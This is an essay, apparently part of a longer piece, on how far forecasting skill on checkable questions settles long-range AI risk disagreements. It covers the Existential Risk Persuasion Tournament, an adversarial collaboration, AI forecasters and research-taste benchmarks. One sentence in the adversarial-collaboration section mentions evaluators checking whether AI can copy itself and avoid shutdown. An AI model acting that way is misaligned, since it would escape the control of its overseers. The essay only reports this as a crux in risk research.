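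Chen measured joint failure among 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. Every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The format of the questions also made a large difference. Chen asked 79 GPQA questions both with and without the answer options. With the options, there was no question that every model got wrong. Without them, every model failed on 10 of the 79, or about 13%. When dozens of models choose from four options, at least one will usually pick the right letter, if only by luck, so multiple-choice tests can hide gaps in what all the models know. (Five language models graded the answers without options, so shared mistakes among the graders could have affected this figure.)

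If people ask A and B an open-ended question, such as what could go wrong with the project, both may leave out the same way the foundations could fail. Comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the omission.

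## Does a good record on questions that can be checked settle those that cannot?

A and B both did very well on the questions people could check. Their records help people decide about the project only if their skill carries over to a question whose answer will come too late to use. Researchers can partly test this by asking the same people for short-range and long-range forecasts, then checking whether those who do best on the short-range questions agree on the long-range ones.

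### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large test of this kind from June to October 2022. According to its *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Superforecasters are people with very accurate records on questions that resolve within about two years. The experts specialized in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

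Over the tournament's four stages, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams that eventually included both groups. The Institute could not wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts about that year, so it paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted each other's forecasts.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 20% and 9%. The groups differed most on AI, for which the tournament's full report gives median extinction probabilities of 3% and 0.38%. At a decision threshold of 1%, like the project's, the two groups would give opposite advice. Yet the participants who were most and least worried about AI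 largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, but this is weak evidence about what a better discussion could achieve. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants later complained that the discussions took place in writing, with teams of mostly anonymous strangers, and that feedback could take more than a week.

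Some of the gap may also come from the difficulty of stating very small probabilities. When the Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An Institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who had more experience with probabilities or had already thought about the risks. But even a tenfold effect could move an estimate across a 1% threshold.

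### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong …* that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The correlations between individuals' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

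Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so more. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
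| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. But faster progress than expected would raise all four scores together, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some climate questions. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Groups with similar overall scores can therefore be strong on different subjects, and anyone choosing whom to trust about AI has to decide how much the other subjects count.

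The near-zero correlations are also hard to interpret. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Suppose the real correlation between forecasting skill and estimates of AI risk were 0.3, but luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores on the 38 questions. The measured correlation would then average 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, and it would fall short of significance about half the time.

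The participants were also similar in skill. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, and a relationship that holds across that whole range could be hard to detect among people near the top of it.

Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Someone who always expects the world to stay much the same can therefore do well on such questions without being able to recognize when it won't. The AI questions tested that ability better, but there were only a few of them. The Institute will be able to score more forecasts in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance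 and the experts 9%.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Institute tried a more intensive discussion, which it describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Institute recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

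The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why their forecasts had changed. The two sides could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the remaining gap.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute expected one of the top cruxes to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of participants. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic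 effects were not strong cruxes, though people often argue about them.

Good cruxes are hard to find partly because, when two people agree on how likely each result of a test is, neither can expect the result to bring them closer on average. Suppose a concerned person at 20% and a skeptic at 0.1% both think a future test is 50% likely to produce an alarming result. That result would move them to 30% and 0.15%, and a reassuring one would move them to 10% and 0.05%. The gap between them would become either 29.85 or 9.95 points, which averages to 19.9, the same as today.

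A useful crux therefore has to be a question whose answer the two people forecast differently. Suppose the concerned person thinks an alarming result is 75% likely, and would put the risk at 24% after it or 8% without it. The skeptic thinks the result is 25% likely, and would put the risk at 0.25% or 0.05%. The skeptic now expects the gap between them to shrink to about 12 percentage points, because the skeptic expects a reassuring result that lowers the concerned person's estimate. The concerned person still expects a gap of almost 20 points. People who agree about most of the near future, as the tournament's participants did, have few such questions to choose from.

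Both sides in the collaboration gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, so the record of underestimating AI progress bears on only part of their dispute. They disagreed more about whether such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future at different times, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. For a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group's median probability was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%.

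A reader of the Institute's results suggested that skeptics can point out that nothing like this has happened before, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain why it would occur, which takes more steps. Another reader agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so one that hardly changes the minds of intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. Both points seem right. The superforecasters' records give their doubts some weight. But assuming that the world usually changes slowly would have helped them on many of the questions scored so far, and that assumption is part of what the two sides dispute.

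Adversarial collaborations may work better when the participants can run a decisive study. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Some said their joint studies had shown when each side's intuition held, but nobody can run a comparable study of an event in 2100.

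### AI forecasters

AI systems now have forecasting records too. These systems usually combine a leading language model with a program that guides it through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concluded that the best systems and the best people were too close to tell apart. In Metaculus's spring tournament of about 50 questions, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third.

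Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best systems scored about 31 on Metaculus's rating scale, compared with 36 for top professional forecasters. If the systems kept improving at the recent rate of 0.9 points a month, they would match those forecasters around the end of 2026. But a single tournament is a noisy test. Only two of the people who finished in the top ten in spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer tournament.

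Comparisons on long-range questions are much rarer. Astral Codex Ten asked two systems, one from Preseen and one from the company FutureSearch, how likely it was that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. They answered 8.8% and 7%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The systems gave probabilities of 2.2% and 1% to a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers.

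These answers are close in percentage points, but two questions can't show how often such systems agree. Agreement may also reflect shared mistakes, since different language models' forecasting errors are often correlated. The treaty forecasts differ by a factor of more than two, so they would lead to opposite advice if the decision threshold were 1.5%.

The blog's author belongs to a movement that is putting money and effort into such a treaty, and did not accept either forecast. The author argued that the systems' good records came from questions such as who will win an election, and that the treaty was unlike any of those questions. AI experts had also beaten superforecasters at predicting AI before. The objection is reasonable, but people could use it against almost any unwelcome forecast of an unusual event, and the author admits that rejecting the first forecast that challenged their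 worldview looks bad.

### Judging research proposals

Some expert judgments, such as which of two research projects was better to pursue, are hard to check even after the fact. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models could make such judgments about AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, then asked ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

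Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general agent benchmarks, scored near chance, as did the remaining models, the lowest at about 41%. With 92 pairs, any score between about 40% and 60% is consistent with guessing, so the test can't rank most of these models. But models that had become much better at other work showed no clear improvement on this task.

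Baig and colleagues found some reasons for the failures. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 got 69% right when the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got about a quarter right on the 18 pairs that answered the same one. Removing the question improved models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points.

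The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of researchers outside their pair only 53% of the time. After discussion, the figure was 49% overall, but it rose from 59% to 68% among researchers who felt strongly confident. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no chance to discuss their answers. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

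Models did better on a test that let them learn from results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The models chose experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human expert on each task to reach the same score. *TasteVal* and TASTE differ in more than feedback, so we can't be sure that feedback explains the contrast. But developers can train models far more easily on problems with measurable results than on judgments that nobody can score. One of TASTE's creators, replying to readers, expects models to get much better at measurable research but is unsure how far that skill will carry over to other research.
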